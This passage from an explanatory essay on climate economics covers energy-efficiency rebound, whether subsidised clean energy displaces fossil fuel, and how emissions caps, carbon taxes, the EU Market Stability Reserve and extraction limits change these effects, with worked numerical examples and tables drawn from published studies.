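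A rebound in energy use also differs from a rebound in emissions. One of the 21 studies examined household efficiency in a Nordic country where electricity causes few emissions. It found an energy rebound of about 40 percent but a carbon rebound of more than 100 percent, because people saved clean electricity while the economy used more energy from dirtier sources.

Brockway and his co-authors give particular weight to a 2009 study by Terry Barker and colleagues, who estimated many of the relationships in their world model from data. The study examined policies that the IEA had proposed and found a rebound of 52 percent by 2030, mostly from higher output. Gillingham and his co-authors use the same study to argue that rebound is moderate, but they cite its 2020 figure of 21 percent, which excludes the direct rebound. The 2030 figure that also excludes it is 41 percent. Much of the apparent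 disagreement therefore comes from choosing different years and counting different channels.

Climate planners often assume a much smaller rebound. In the 2012 edition of its main energy forecast, the IEA assumed an economy-wide rebound of 10 percent, and Brockway and his co-authors found no mention of the assumption in later editions. To save 10 units of energy, the world needs efficiency improvements with a potential saving of about 11 units if the rebound is 10 percent, and 20 if it is 50 percent.

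### Looking for rebound in past data

Historical comparisons suggest a very large rebound. Arthur van Benthem found that developing countries use about as much energy per dollar of income as today's rich countries did when they were equally poor, even though many of the products they buy are far more efficient. People seem to have used the savings to buy more energy-intensive goods. But they might have bought cars and air conditioners as they got richer even without the efficiency gains. Rob Hart tried to separate the two explanations with a model based on data from rich countries. He attributed a 50 percent rebound to efficiency and the rest of the lost energy savings to higher incomes.

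Sebastian Rausch and Hagen Schwerin compared American energy use from 1960 to 2011 with a simulation in which energy and machines kept their original prices, and found a rebound of 102 percent. In their model, firms choose how much energy a machine will use when they buy it and can't change it afterwards. When equipment gets cheaper, they choose more efficient machines but also buy more of them. Stern considers this probably the most credible calibrated model, but he notes that in it cheaper equipment raises energy use whatever values the researchers choose. The data determine how much of the efficiency gain came from cheaper equipment, but not whether cheaper equipment causes backfire.

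*Estimating the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect Using Empirically Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions* (Bruns, Moneta and Stern, 2019) makes fewer assumptions about how the economy works. It uses monthly American data from 1992 to 2016, and quarterly data going back to 1973, on energy use, energy prices and GDP. The model predicts each series from the past values of all three. Its prediction errors mix separate disturbances, such as a jump in the oil price or a burst of growth, and a statistical procedure splits them into components that are as independent of one another as possible. The researchers treat the component with the largest immediate effect on energy use as a change in efficiency, and track what follows. Energy use falls at first, but after about four years the saving has disappeared, a rebound of around 100 percent.

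The method can't detect rebound that happens immediately. Suppose a new engine could save 1 percent of fuel, but carmakers use a quarter of that saving to build heavier cars. The measured initial saving would be 0.75 percent. If the final saving is 0.5 percent, the true rebound is 50 percent, but the method would give an estimate of 33 percent.

Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2021), in *Do Energy Efficiency Improvements Reduce Energy Use?*, extend the method to France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. They also add data from 41 to 56 other economic series per country, so they are less likely to mistake a recession for better technology. They find a rebound of 78 to 101 percent after two years, and the margin of error includes 100 percent in every country.

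The main weakness of both studies is that they don't observe technology. They infer efficiency from changes in energy use that nothing else in the model explains. In the second study, a typical disturbance of this kind reduces national energy use by 1.8 percent within a month in the United States and by 5.3 percent in France. For comparison, Brockway and his co-authors report that the energy used per dollar of world GDP has fallen by about 1.2 percent a year since 1971.

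New machines don't spread fast enough to explain such large monthly changes. Some of the disturbances are probably strikes, factory shutdowns or errors in the statistics. When a strike ended, energy use would return to normal, and the method would count the recovery as a 100 percent rebound. Stern, who worked on both studies, accepts that critics can easily question whether the first one identified an efficiency improvement. The results are good evidence that unexplained drops in energy use tend not to last, but weaker evidence about what happens when cars or factories become more efficient.

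### Is rebound a bad thing?

Gillingham and his co-authors argue that the debate about backfire distracts from whether efficiency policy makes people better off. They guess that the total rebound rarely exceeds 60 percent, made up of 30 percent from consumers' responses, 25 percent from lower energy prices and 5 percent from growth. They expect growth to add little because they think firms can't easily use energy in place of workers and equipment.

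They also dismissed two statistical studies that found backfire, partly because no economics journal had published them. That objection is now weaker, since Bruns and his co-authors later published their estimate in *Energy Economics*. But cause and effect are still hard to prove. Across a whole economy, a rebound of around half has more support than backfire, though the 60 percent ceiling is also a judgement.

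Even a large rebound can be good for people. Someone who insulates their house and then heats a cold bedroom uses more energy than predicted because the warmth is worth more to them than the money it costs. The rebound makes society worse off only if the pollution and other harm it causes outweigh such benefits.

In the car example, the driver saves $300 on fuel for the 10,000 km she was driving anyway. She values the extra 400 km at between 12 and 15 cents a kilometre, the new and old fuel costs, so she gains an average of about 1.5 cents a kilometre on them, or $6 in total. Those extra trips burn 32 litres of petrol, which emits about 74 kg of CO2. If petrol is untaxed and the damage from CO2 is more than about $80 a tonne, the extra trips do more harm than good. The new engine is still worthwhile, because she burns 168 litres less overall. A fuel tax equal to the damage would discourage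 only the trips that are worth less to her than their full cost, including the damage.

Most economy-wide models assume that efficiency gains are free, as the new engine was. Gillingham and his co-authors call this a "zero-cost breakthrough" and distinguish it from an improvement that the government requires. If a rule adds $600 a year to the cost of owning a car and saves $252 in fuel, drivers are poorer. Some will give up their car, and others will have less to spend on everything else. Don Fullerton and Chi Ta show in a theoretical model that tightening a costly standard can therefore save more energy than the standard requires. Rebound is then negative, but the extra saving comes from a lower standard of living.

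Fullerton and Ta also find that cheaper technology can raise energy use when an efficiency standard is already in force. Suppose the law requires new cars to use no more than 8 litres per 100 km, and carmakers do only what it requires. Publicly funded research then makes it cheaper to build engines that meet the standard. Carmakers still sell cars that use 8 litres per 100 km, but the cars cost less, so more people buy them and petrol use rises. To save energy, the government would have to tighten the standard as the technology improved.

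## When subsidised clean energy adds to fossil energy instead of replacing it

A subsidy for wind or solar power makes energy cheaper, much as a better engine makes driving cheaper. Buyers switch from fossil to clean energy, which lowers fossil use, but they also use more energy in total, which can raise fossil use.

Subsidies that make solar power cheaper can also increase gas use. Suppose the lower price leads a company to open a factory that runs on solar power by day and gas-fired power at night. If generating the factory's night-time power burns more gas than the new solar farms save elsewhere, the subsidies have raised fossil fuel use.

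### When the demand effect wins

*The Macroeconomics of Clean Energy Subsidies* (Casey, Jeon and Traeger, 2023) explains when a subsidy raises fossil use. Firms buy fossil energy until the last unit is worth only what it costs. They buy more if additional clean energy makes that last unit more valuable, as in the factory example, and less if it makes the unit less valuable.

In the equations that most models of climate and economic growth use, two elasticities determine whether subsidised clean energy replaces fossil energy or adds to it. One is the elasticity of substitution between clean and fossil energy. The other is the price elasticity of demand for energy services, the useful energy that firms get from both sources together.

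Suppose a subsidy lowers the price of clean energy by 10 percent, and firms spend 40 percent of their energy budget on it. The average price of energy falls by about 4 percent. If the demand elasticity is 1.09, firms use about 4.4 percent more energy services. The price of fossil energy hasn't changed, so it is now about 4 percent higher relative to the average. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.95, firms use about 3.8 percent less fossil energy for each unit of energy services. Fossil use therefore rises by about 0.6 percent. In general, for small changes:

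change in fossil use = (demand elasticity − elasticity of substitution) × clean share of energy spending × fall in clean price

Fossil use rises only if the elasticity of substitution is smaller than the demand elasticity. The clean share and the size of the subsidy affect how much fossil use changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

The demand elasticity of 1.09 comes from assuming that firms always spend the same share of their income on energy. If energy gets 1 percent cheaper, they have to use about 1 percent more to keep that share constant, plus a little more because cheap energy also raises output. The exact formula is

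demand elasticity = 1 ÷ (1 − energy's share of output)

In slides from November 2023, Casey and colleagues put the energy share at 4 to 8 percent. The cutoff for the elasticity of substitution is then 1.04 at a 4 percent share and 1.09 at 8 percent.

### Simulating a 20 percent subsidy

Casey and his co-authors then simulate the American economy with a subsidy that covers 20 percent of the price of clean energy, roughly what the Inflation Reduction Act offered utility-scale solar and offshore wind. They use two values for the elasticity of substitution, 0.95 and 1.85, because published estimates disagree. For the higher value, they also look for the constant subsidy and the constant tax on fossil energy that leave people best off.

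| Policy | Elasticity of substitution | Fossil energy use and emissions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% subsidy | 0.95 | +1.6% | −0.16% |
| 20% subsidy | 1.85 | −6.6% | about 0 |
| Best constant subsidy (11%) | 1.85 | −3.4% | +0.05% |
| Best constant tax on fossil energy (44%) | 1.85 | −40% | +0.7% |

All changes are relative to having no policy. Welfare includes climate damage, and welfare changes are expressed as the permanent change in consumption that would have the same effect on welfare.

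The 20 percent subsidy raises total energy use by about 10 percent with either elasticity. Clean energy use rises by about 25 percent with the lower elasticity and 40 percent with the higher one. The best subsidy is smaller than 20 percent because a larger one draws too many workers and too much equipment into producing energy.

A tax on fossil energy encourages the same switch to clean energy, but it also makes energy more expensive, so total energy use falls by 20 percent. This fall is the main reason the tax reduces emissions so much more than any subsidy in the model.

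The simulation is not a forecast of what the Inflation Reduction Act will do. It assumes a permanent subsidy starting in 2025, whereas Congress ended many of the credits early. It also treats fossil energy as a single fuel whose carbon content per unit falls by about 2.3 percent a year regardless of policy. In the model, a subsidy therefore can't reduce emissions by replacing mostly coal, which emits far more CO2 than gas for the same electricity.

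Casey and colleagues keep the same condition in a later version, listed in Williams College's 2025 working paper series, but state the pessimistic result more cautiously. The 2023 abstract says that subsidies raise emissions "at standard parameter values", while the later one says that they do so under "some commonly used parameter values". Both versions find that greater substitutability would allow the tax credits to reduce emissions modestly, and that a tax on fossil energy would work much better.

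### How easily clean energy replaces fossil energy

The estimate of 0.95 is only weakly related to the choice between clean and fossil energy. Hassler, Krusell and colleagues (2019), in *Integrated Assessment in a Multi-region World with Multiple Energy Sources*, explain that it is the average of three elasticities from Stern's 2012 survey of 47 studies: between oil and coal, oil and electricity, and coal and electricity. Oil and coal are both fossil fuels, and much of the world's electricity comes from coal. We can't infer much about how readily a power company can replace coal with solar from how readily a factory switches from oil to coal.

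An elasticity below 1 also implies that an economy can't run without fossil energy, however cheap clean energy becomes. That may have been a fair description of transport in the past, but it can't be true of electricity in every country, since Iceland generates nearly all of its electricity from hydropower and geothermal energy.

The higher value of 1.85 summarises the elasticities that Chris Papageorgiou, Marianne Saam and Patrick Schulte estimated in a 2017 study, which were about 2 for the electricity sector and between 1.5 and 3 for other sectors. Casey and his co-authors point out that these estimates don't translate directly to the whole economy, because the economy-wide elasticity also depends on how activity shifts between sectors. Other modellers have since tried higher values too, such as the range from 1.5 to 5 in *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026).

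American history suggests a lower elasticity. The 2023 slides show that the fossil share of energy spending stayed fairly steady between 1970 and 2020, although fossil fuel became more expensive. If the price of clean energy had been constant, this would imply an elasticity of about 1.05, almost exactly the cutoff. But for most of those years clean energy meant dams and nuclear reactors, which companies couldn't simply build whenever fossil fuel prices rose. Power companies today can order solar panels and batteries, so the historical estimate probably understates how readily they can switch.

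The elasticity can also change. Solar farms all produce at the same time, so each new one lowers the price of power when the others are selling. *A global CO2 price* (Hassler, 2020) gives this as one reason the elasticity isn't higher. Cheaper storage and more power lines would reduce the problem, and Casey et al. consider both essential for subsidies to cut emissions effectively. Subsidising batteries might therefore do more for the climate than spending the same money on solar panels.

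### How much more energy people use

The demand elasticity matters just as much, and the value of 1.09 is high. It follows from the same textbook assumption that guarantees backfire in Saunders's model of efficiency. If firms can't replace workers and machines with energy so easily, the demand elasticity is

elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs ÷ (1 − energy's share of output)

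The demand elasticity is only 0.65 if the energy share is 8 percent and the value in the top line is 0.6, the lower end of the range Stern cites. The table applies the earlier formula to a 10 percent fall in the price of clean energy, again with a clean share of 40 percent.

| Elasticity between clean and fossil energy | Change in fossil use, demand elasticity 1.09 | Change in fossil use, demand elasticity 0.65 |
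|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.4% | +0.6% |
| 0.95 | +0.6% | −1.2% |
| 1.09 | 0 | −1.8% |
| 1.85 | −3.0% | −4.8% |
| 3 | −7.6% | −9.4% |

With the lower demand elasticity, the subsidy reduces fossil use even if the elasticity of substitution is 0.95. The prediction that subsidies raise emissions therefore requires both a low estimate of the elasticity of substitution and a high estimate of the demand elasticity.

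Casey and his co-authors chose their demand elasticity to match long-run patterns in American energy use and spending. A longer period doesn't necessarily favour the demand effect, because although people respond more to prices over decades than over a few years, firms also find it easier to switch fuels.

### Cheaper clean technology around the world

Research that lowers the cost of clean energy has similar effects to a subsidy. Hassler et al. simulate this cost reduction in a model with five regions that use fuel and one that exports oil. When clean energy gets 2 percent cheaper every year, world emissions end up higher than without the improvement. The oil-exporting region sells a fixed fraction of its remaining stock each period, so the increase comes from coal.

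If the price of coal rises over time while clean energy gets cheaper, however, temperatures follow almost the same path as under a worldwide carbon tax set equal to the damage from emissions. In his 2020 summary of this research, Hassler puts the rise at 2 percent a year and suggests that governments could bring it about with a tax or by halting technical progress in coal mining.

These simulations use an elasticity of substitution of 0.95 and an energy share of 5.5 percent, which puts the cutoff at about 1.06. Because the elasticity is below the cutoff, emissions must rise when clean energy gets cheaper, regardless of the other data. The model also predicts that coal use will grow fortyfold over 200 years without climate policy, so it is a doubtful guide to a world where clean power already competes with coal on price.

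The earlier *Climate policy* (Hassler, Krusell and Nycander, 2016) was less pessimistic. It concluded that clean energy subsidies help the climate to the extent that they make clean technology outcompete coal. A model with a constant elasticity can't represent this well, because in such a model no price makes power companies abandon coal altogether.

### Why a detailed energy model finds lower emissions

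John Bistline, Neil Mehrotra and Catherine Wolfram studied the Inflation Reduction Act with REGEN, the Electric Power Research Institute's detailed model of the American energy system. According to Casey and his co-authors, REGEN predicts that the law would reduce emissions by 6 to 11 percent compared with no policy.

This is close to the 6.6 percent fall that Casey et al. find with the higher elasticity of substitution, but it doesn't show that the higher elasticity is right. REGEN takes the demand for energy services as given. People in the model can switch to more or less efficient machines, but they don't drive further when electricity gets cheaper. The model therefore leaves out much of the response that could raise fossil use.

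If the demand elasticity is zero and the elasticity of substitution is 0.95, the earlier formula implies that a 20 percent subsidy reduces fossil use by roughly 8 percent. The simulation, which allowed demand to grow, produced a 1.6 percent increase with the same elasticity of substitution. The two kinds of model could therefore give opposite results for whether emissions rise, even if both assume that buyers switch fuels equally easily.

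Casey and his co-authors argue that REGEN overstates the reduction for this reason. They are right about the direction of the error, but the error is probably modest over about the first decade. The studies of American households described earlier found that a 10 percent fall in the electricity price raises use by only about 1 percent. REGEN's other advantage is that it represents the energy sector in much more detail, instead of summarising every choice between clean and fossil energy in one elasticity.

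*Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* (2026) cites several studies of the reverse case, the 2025 cuts to the tax credits. They project that the cuts will raise energy prices by 2030, reduce clean energy investment and put emissions targets further out of reach. Higher prices should also discourage some energy use, but these studies project that the loss of clean energy will have a larger effect on emissions.

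### Subsidies and learning

Companies often get better at making solar panels and wind turbines as they produce more of them, which gives governments another reason to subsidise clean energy. Casey and his co-authors show that this learning doesn't change whether a subsidy raises or lowers fossil use. It makes clean energy cheaper still, which strengthens whichever effect already dominates. A subsidy could therefore leave people better off through cheaper technology while making climate change worse.

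Learning can greatly affect whether a subsidy is worth its cost. Hahn, Hendren and colleagues include it when they compare 96 tax and spending policies in *A Welfare Analysis of Policies Impacting Climate Change*. They find that subsidies for producing clean energy, such as wind power credits, bring larger benefits per dollar of public money than any other subsidy they study, including those for electric cars. Barrett (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, concludes instead that production subsidies are ineffective because they weaken the incentive to innovate, and he favours research subsidies paid for by a carbon tax.

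### Measuring displacement

Displacement is the amount of fossil energy that each added unit of clean energy replaces. It can be low even when a subsidy reduces emissions. In the simulation by Casey and his co-authors, an economy that starts with 60 units of fossil energy and 40 of clean energy would, with the higher elasticity, add 16 clean units and use 4 fewer fossil units. Each added clean unit would displace only a quarter of a fossil unit, and total energy use would rise by 12 units.

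A subsidy can displace fossil energy only if it produces clean energy that companies would not have supplied anyway. The Inflation Reduction Act paid a bonus for projects in "energy communities", mostly places with a history of fossil fuel jobs. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026) finds that these places produced 31 percent more renewable energy than comparison counties after the law passed. Some developers may have moved projects between counties to get the bonus, so the national increase could be smaller. The comparison also doesn't measure how much coal or gas the additional power replaced.

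The best-known estimate of displacement comes from the sociologist Richard York's *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?* (2012), which compared most of the world's countries over fifty years. York found that each unit of non-fossil energy displaced less than a quarter of a unit of fossil energy, and each unit of non-fossil electricity less than a tenth of a unit of fossil electricity. He concluded that expanding clean energy would not be enough to suppress fossil fuel use.

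His figures describe the past reasonably well, but they may not measure what clean energy caused. Suppose energy demand grows by 100 units in one country and by 20 in another, and each meets half of the growth with clean energy. The first country adds 50 clean and 50 fossil units, and the second adds 10 of each. Fossil energy seems to rise one for one with clean energy. But without the clean energy, both countries would have needed twice as much additional fossil energy, so each clean unit displaced one fossil unit. Researchers can reduce this problem by adjusting for income, but two equally rich countries may still differ in how hot their summers are or how much aluminium they smelt.

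National statistics can also miss displacement that happens abroad. When French nuclear plants export power to Italy, the drop in gas use appears in Italy's figures. A country that already gets nearly all its electricity from dams has almost no fossil power left to displace. York's data also end before solar power became cheap, so they mostly cover dams and nuclear reactors.

A newer study, *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, covers 146 countries from 1960 to 2021 and again finds only partial displacement. Displacement was higher on average in middle-ranking economies than in the richest ones, which suggests that existing fossil fuel infrastructure may slow the change. But this study, too, compares national energy use, so growing demand could hide some of the displacement.

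### What happened to electricity in 2025

Recent electricity data are hard to reconcile with each unit of clean power displacing as little as a tenth of a unit of fossil power. In Ember's world figures for 2025, clean generation grew by 887 terawatt-hours and demand by 849, so fossil generation fell. The table shows how much demand would have grown without the additional clean power, at different displacement rates.

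| Fossil power displaced by each unit of clean power | Demand growth without the added clean power, terawatt-hours | Share of actual demand growth caused by clean power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 184 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 406 | 52% |
| 0.8 | 672 | 21% |
| 1 | 849 | 0% |

If displacement in 2025 had been only a tenth, new clean power would have created almost all of that year's growth in electricity demand, or about 2.5 percent of world electricity use. With a demand elasticity of 0.1, one year of new clean power would have had to make electricity about 25 percent cheaper than it would otherwise have been. Even displacement of a half would have required a price about 14 percent lower. Neither price drop seems likely, so displacement was probably well above a half.

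This calculation may overstate how much fossil energy is displaced. Where power cuts are common, new solar panels may supply electricity at hours when people previously had none, which raises use without any fall in the price. Demand also responds more to price over several years, as companies build factories and data centres where power is cheap, so displacement could be lower over a decade than in the first year.

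A single year is also too short to establish a trend, especially since coal emissions are projected to rise slightly in 2026. Clean energy competes most directly with fossil fuel in the electricity sector. Solar panels do little to replace the oil that ships and aircraft burn.

### Homes with solar panels

Household data avoid some problems of national comparisons because researchers can observe the same home before and after it gets solar panels. Qiu, Kahn and Xing (2019), in *Quantifying the rebound effects of residential solar panel adoption*, used electricity records from 277 homes with panels and about 4,000 without in Phoenix, Arizona. For each additional kilowatt-hour the panels generated, households used 0.18 kilowatt-hours more electricity. The other 0.82 reduced what they took from the grid or went to other users.

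The reason for the increase is less clear than its size. A household that can sell spare solar power at the full retail price loses that income when it runs the air conditioner, so electricity costs it as much as before. It may still use more because its bills are lower, or because the people in it think of solar power as free. Some families may also install panels because they are about to buy an electric car. The car would raise their electricity use with or without panels, but it would also replace petrol, so part of the measured increase could accompany lower emissions.

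## What an emissions cap, a carbon price or an extraction limit changes

The households in Phoenix used more electricity once they had solar panels, which cancelled part of the saving in fossil fuel. Under a binding emissions cap, their extra use could not have raised total emissions. Power stations would have needed permits for any extra CO2, and because the number of permits is fixed, someone else would have had to emit less.

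### How a cap absorbs rebound

Suppose companies would emit 150 million tonnes if permits were free, and 1 million tonnes less for each dollar the permit price rises. If the government issues permits for 100 million tonnes, the price settles at $50, because 150 − 50 = 100.

Clean technology then lowers demand to 130 minus the price. At $50, companies would want only 80 million permits, so the price falls to $30, where they want all 100 million again. Cheaper energy leads people to use more of it. This adds 10 million tonnes to demand, a rebound of 50 percent, and raises the permit price to $40.

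| | Emissions without a cap | Emissions with a cap of 100 | Permit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before clean technology | 150 | 100 | $50 |
| With clean technology, no rebound | 130 | 100 | $30 |
| With clean technology and rebound | 140 | 100 | $40 |

Under an emissions cap, people still drive further and heat more rooms when efficiency improves. This rebound raises the price of permits, which makes other companies cut their emissions by the same amount. Permit buyers therefore pay more, but the climate is unaffected.

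This works only while the cap binds. If clean technology lowers demand to 90 minus the price, companies don't need all the permits, so the price drops to zero and emissions are 90. A rebound of 5 then raises emissions to 95, as it would without a cap. Where companies can save permits for later years, as in the European Union, a temporary surplus may not push the price to zero, because companies may need the permits when the cap tightens.

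### What clean energy support achieves under a cap

Under a fixed cap, clean energy support doesn't lower total emissions, just as rebound doesn't raise them. In the example, clean technology should have saved 20 million tonnes, but the permit price fell by $20 and other companies emitted the 20 million tonnes instead. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one part of a waterbed moves the water elsewhere. A government that subsidises wind farms under such a cap mainly makes permits cheaper for steelworks and coal plants.

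The government can avoid this by lowering the cap as the technology improves. If companies could tolerate a permit price of $50 before, the government can now issue only 80 million permits and keep the price at $50. It can also cancel permits when it closes power stations. Germany planned to do this as it phased out coal, according to *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox* (Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl, 2021).

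Clean energy support may also help a cap survive politically. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed to stop cancelling surplus permits. *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (The Brussels Times) links this proposal to concern about high and volatile energy prices. *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action* (Dwyer, 2026) reports that in July the Commission proposed slowing the fall in emissions under the cap from 2031. If governments loosen caps when energy gets expensive, technology that keeps the permit price down protects the limit. By the same reasoning, a large rebound could weaken the limit by raising the permit price.

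### Why a carbon price gives less certainty

A carbon tax of $50 a tonne would also have held emissions at 100 million tonnes at the start. But the tax stays at $50 when clean technology arrives, so emissions fall to 80 million tonnes and then rise to 90 million because of rebound. Under a tax, clean energy support reduces emissions and rebound increases them.

A carbon tax can still make the rebound smaller. In the earlier car example, a better engine cuts the fuel cost of a kilometre from 15 cents to 12, and the driver drives about 4 percent further. If the government introduces a tax of $80 a tonne at the same time, the cost falls only to about 13.5 cents, and she drives about 2 percent further. A tax of roughly $160 would keep the cost at 15 cents and prevent the extra driving. If the fleet grew and cars became still more efficient, the government would have to keep raising the tax.

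Governments often choose caps because they want certainty about emissions. Gerlagh and his co-authors mention another reason in the European Union, where member states can adopt a cap by majority vote but need unanimous agreement for an EU-wide tax.

Many carbon markets combine a cap with limits on the price. *Overlapping climate policies* (Ritz, 2024) lists price corridors, which limit how far the permit price can fall or rise, in the British market, the joint market of California and Québec, and the market run by a group of north-eastern American states. Suppose the government in the example refuses to sell permits for less than $40. After clean technology arrives, companies buy only 90 million permits at that price, so emissions fall by 10 million tonnes. The rebound then raises emissions back to 100 million tonnes. Any rule that lets support for clean energy reduce the number of permits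 in use also lets rebound increase it.

Emissions can also move between countries inside the same market. Ritz gives the example of a country that closes its coal plants and imports electricity instead. If generating the imported power emits as much CO2 as the closed plants did, the policy doesn't reduce emissions, whatever the permit rules. If a country closes gas plants and imports coal power, demand for permits rises. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (Perino, Ritz and van Benthem, 2025) finds that some national policies add to the effect of a shared carbon price, while others raise total emissions.

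### Limits that start late or leave countries out

A limit that governments announce years in advance gives fuel owners time to sell before it takes effect. In the earlier two-period example with rising extraction costs, owners sell 40 units of oil in period one and 40 in period two. Suppose governments announce in period one that they will permit only 10 units in period two. Owners then compete for those sales, which drives the price they receive down to the cost of extracting the last unit sold.

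If owners still sold 40 units in period one, the last unit in period two would cost 50 to extract, so they would receive 50 per unit. The fortieth unit, which costs 40 to extract, would earn a profit of 10 if they kept it, worth 5 in period one. Selling it now earns 20. Owners therefore sell more in period one, up to 47.5 units, where selling and waiting are equally profitable. Early extraction rises by 7.5 units and later extraction falls by 30. With a fixed stock of 80 units that cost nothing to extract, the same limit would move 10 units from period two to period one without changing the total.

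Governments can prevent early sales by starting the limit at once, for example with a ceiling of 40 units in period one. The estimate that passing the Waxman-Markey bill would have raised oil use by 2 percent concerns the time between the bill's passage and the start of its limits. But advance warning also deters investors from building coal plants, and in the energy models described earlier this effect outweighed early sales of fuel.

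A limit that covers only some countries causes leakage, an increase in emissions elsewhere that is measured as a share of the cut at home. Countries with a cap buy less oil, so the world price falls and other countries buy more. Factories may also move to places where they don't need permits. Simulations usually put leakage at 5 to 30 percent, while most studies of what companies did after climate laws passed find little or no effect.

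Sinn argues that leakage could exceed 100 percent at first. Suppose the countries with a cap use 10 units less, and owners who expect the cap to tighten sell 5 units more. The other countries then burn 15 units more, so leakage is 150 percent. This requires owners to sell more when the price falls, and in Kellogg's main version only Saudi Arabia and its neighbours do.

Charging importers for the carbon emitted in making steel or cement, as the European Union does, gives manufacturers less reason to move abroad, but it does nothing about the lower world price of oil.

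### How the European cap produced its own green paradox

The European Union's cap has not been fixed since 2018. After the recession that began in 2008, companies built up a large surplus of permits, and from 2012 the price was below €10 a tonne. The EU responded with the Market Stability Reserve. Under the 2018 rules, when companies hold more than 833 million saved permits, the EU withholds permits equal to 24 percent of their savings from that year's auctions and places them in the reserve. When savings fall below 400 million, it returns 100 million permits a year to the market. From 2023 it also permanently cancels permits when the reserve gets too large.

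Total emissions therefore depend on how many permits companies save:

total emissions = permits issued − permits cancelled

When companies save more permits, more enter the reserve and the EU cancels more of them. A policy that reduces emissions today leaves companies with spare permits, so the total number of permits falls. But if companies learn today that a policy will reduce emissions in twenty years, they expect permits to be cheap by then and have less reason to save them. They use more now, so fewer enter the reserve and the EU cancels fewer.

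A two-period example shows both effects. Suppose the EU cancels one permit for every two that companies save, and a change in the permit price affects emissions equally in both periods. Suppose also that a policy cuts the demand for permits by 90 tonnes in either period one or period two.

| | Cut in period one | Cut in period two, announced in period one |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in period one | −60 | +60 |
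| Permits saved | +60 | −60 |
| Permits cancelled | +30 | −30 |
| Emissions in period two | +30 | −30 |
| Total emissions | −30 | +30 |

If the period-two policy comes as a surprise, companies have already decided how many permits to save, and total emissions don't change.

Gerlagh and colleagues estimate the size of these effects with a model of the European market from 2019 to 2066, fitted to the jump in permit prices after the 2018 reform. In the model, a policy announced and carried out in 2020 that reduces demand by a million tonnes lowers total emissions by 0.97 million tonnes. If the same policy is announced in 2020 but carried out in 2048 or later, total emissions rise by 0.86 million tonnes. They point out that this is worse than Sinn's original paradox, because total emissions increase.

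In the main scenario that Gerlagh and his co-authors model, the EU cancels 6.9 billion permits, which reduces emissions far more than any plausible green paradox adds. They therefore do not conclude that the EU should stop cancelling permits. The harm comes from other climate policies that governments announce long before they take effect. The figure of 0.86 also assumes that companies foresee the permit market perfectly for decades. A power company may well save permits for 2030, but it probably isn't thinking about 2048. Gerlagh and his co-authors call this a strong assumption, though they expect the mechanism to matter even if foresight is imperfect.

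The EU has changed the rules since then. By October 2026 it had cancelled over 3 billion permits and was cancelling any in the reserve above 400 million. The Commission proposed ending cancellation, but governments and the European Parliament rejected that plan and agreed on 20 October to raise the threshold to 700 million, The Brussels Times reports. Parliament approved the change on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, but the member states still had to adopt it formally, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*.

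The higher threshold spares up to 300 million permits from cancellation but doesn't remove the green paradox. As long as the reserve holds more than 700 million, the EU still cancels one permit for each additional one that goes in. If the reserve shrinks below that level, added permits stay there and can return to the market later, so the cap acts more like a fixed one. Announcing a policy early would then not raise total emissions, but an immediate policy wouldn't lower them either.

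A separate Commission proposal from July 2026 would cut the share of savings that goes into the reserve each year from 24 to 12 percent, according to Linklaters' *EU ETS Commission publishes proposal for the revised Emissions Trading System*. That would weaken both the green paradox and the benefit of early action.

Gerlagh and his co-authors suggest two better remedies. The EU could issue fewer permits whenever it announces a policy that will reduce demand, or it could cancel permits when their price falls. An expected drop in demand lowers the price now, even if the drop is decades away, so cancelling permits in response to the price would reduce total emissions no matter when the policy takes effect.

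A rule based on price can also loosen a cap. The EU's second carbon market, which covers heating and road fuel, is due to start fully in 2028. *EU deal tightens carbon pricing rules to curb volatility in road transport*, in The Brussels Times, describes a provisional deal under which the EU could release 40 million additional permits, twice as many as before, when the price exceeds €45 a tonne in 2020 prices. If drivers with efficient cars travel further and push the price above that level, some of this rebound will increase total emissions.

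### Limiting extraction instead of emissions

Governments could also limit fuel extraction. If every country took part and the fuel couldn't be stored, this would limit emissions as effectively as a cap on burning it. Any extra demand from rebound would raise the price of fuel instead of the price of permits.

An emissions cap and an extraction limit differ mainly in who gets the money. In the cap example, buyers pay $50 a tonne for 100 million permits, or $5 billion, which goes to the government if it auctions them. Under an extraction limit, fuel becomes scarce and its owners collect the $5 billion through a higher price. Oil-exporting countries therefore have more reason to accept a limit on extraction than a cap on their customers' emissions.

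If only some countries limit extraction, leakage runs in the opposite direction. When they close their coal mines, the world price of coal rises and other countries open new ones. To prevent this, the economist Bård Harstad proposed in *Buy Coal!* (2012) that countries that want to protect the climate buy foreign deposits and leave them in the ground. They should choose deposits that are only just worth mining. If coal sells for $100 a tonne and costs $98 a tonne to mine, the owner earns $2 a tonne, and so should be willing to sell the mining rights for little more than $2 a tonne.

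Buying these deposits also prevents leakage. When the buyers later close mines at home and the coal price rises, they already own the foreign mines that would have opened in response. In Harstad's model, the buyers don't need to restrict their own consumers, so consumers everywhere pay the same price for coal and emissions don't shift abroad. He shows the outcome is as efficient as a worldwide agreement, even though some countries never sign one.

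In practice, an owner who knows that the price is about to go up will ask for more than $2. A country could also sell its deposits and seize them back under a new government. Every country that cares about the climate would rather let others pay. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of its Yasuní national park in the ground if other countries paid it $3.6 billion. It gave up in 2013 after receiving only a tiny fraction of that sum.

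Sinn favours a worldwide cap. He would first extend emissions trading to the United States, China and India, then persuade most other countries to join. The first step would have brought 71 percent of the world's CO2 under the system in 2015. Sinn objects to a carbon tax because no government can commit its successors, and that objection applies to a cap as well. But fossil fuel owners who expect a worldwide cap to tighten can't respond by selling more today if today's cap already binds. Until the cap takes effect, they still can, and countries might negotiate for years.

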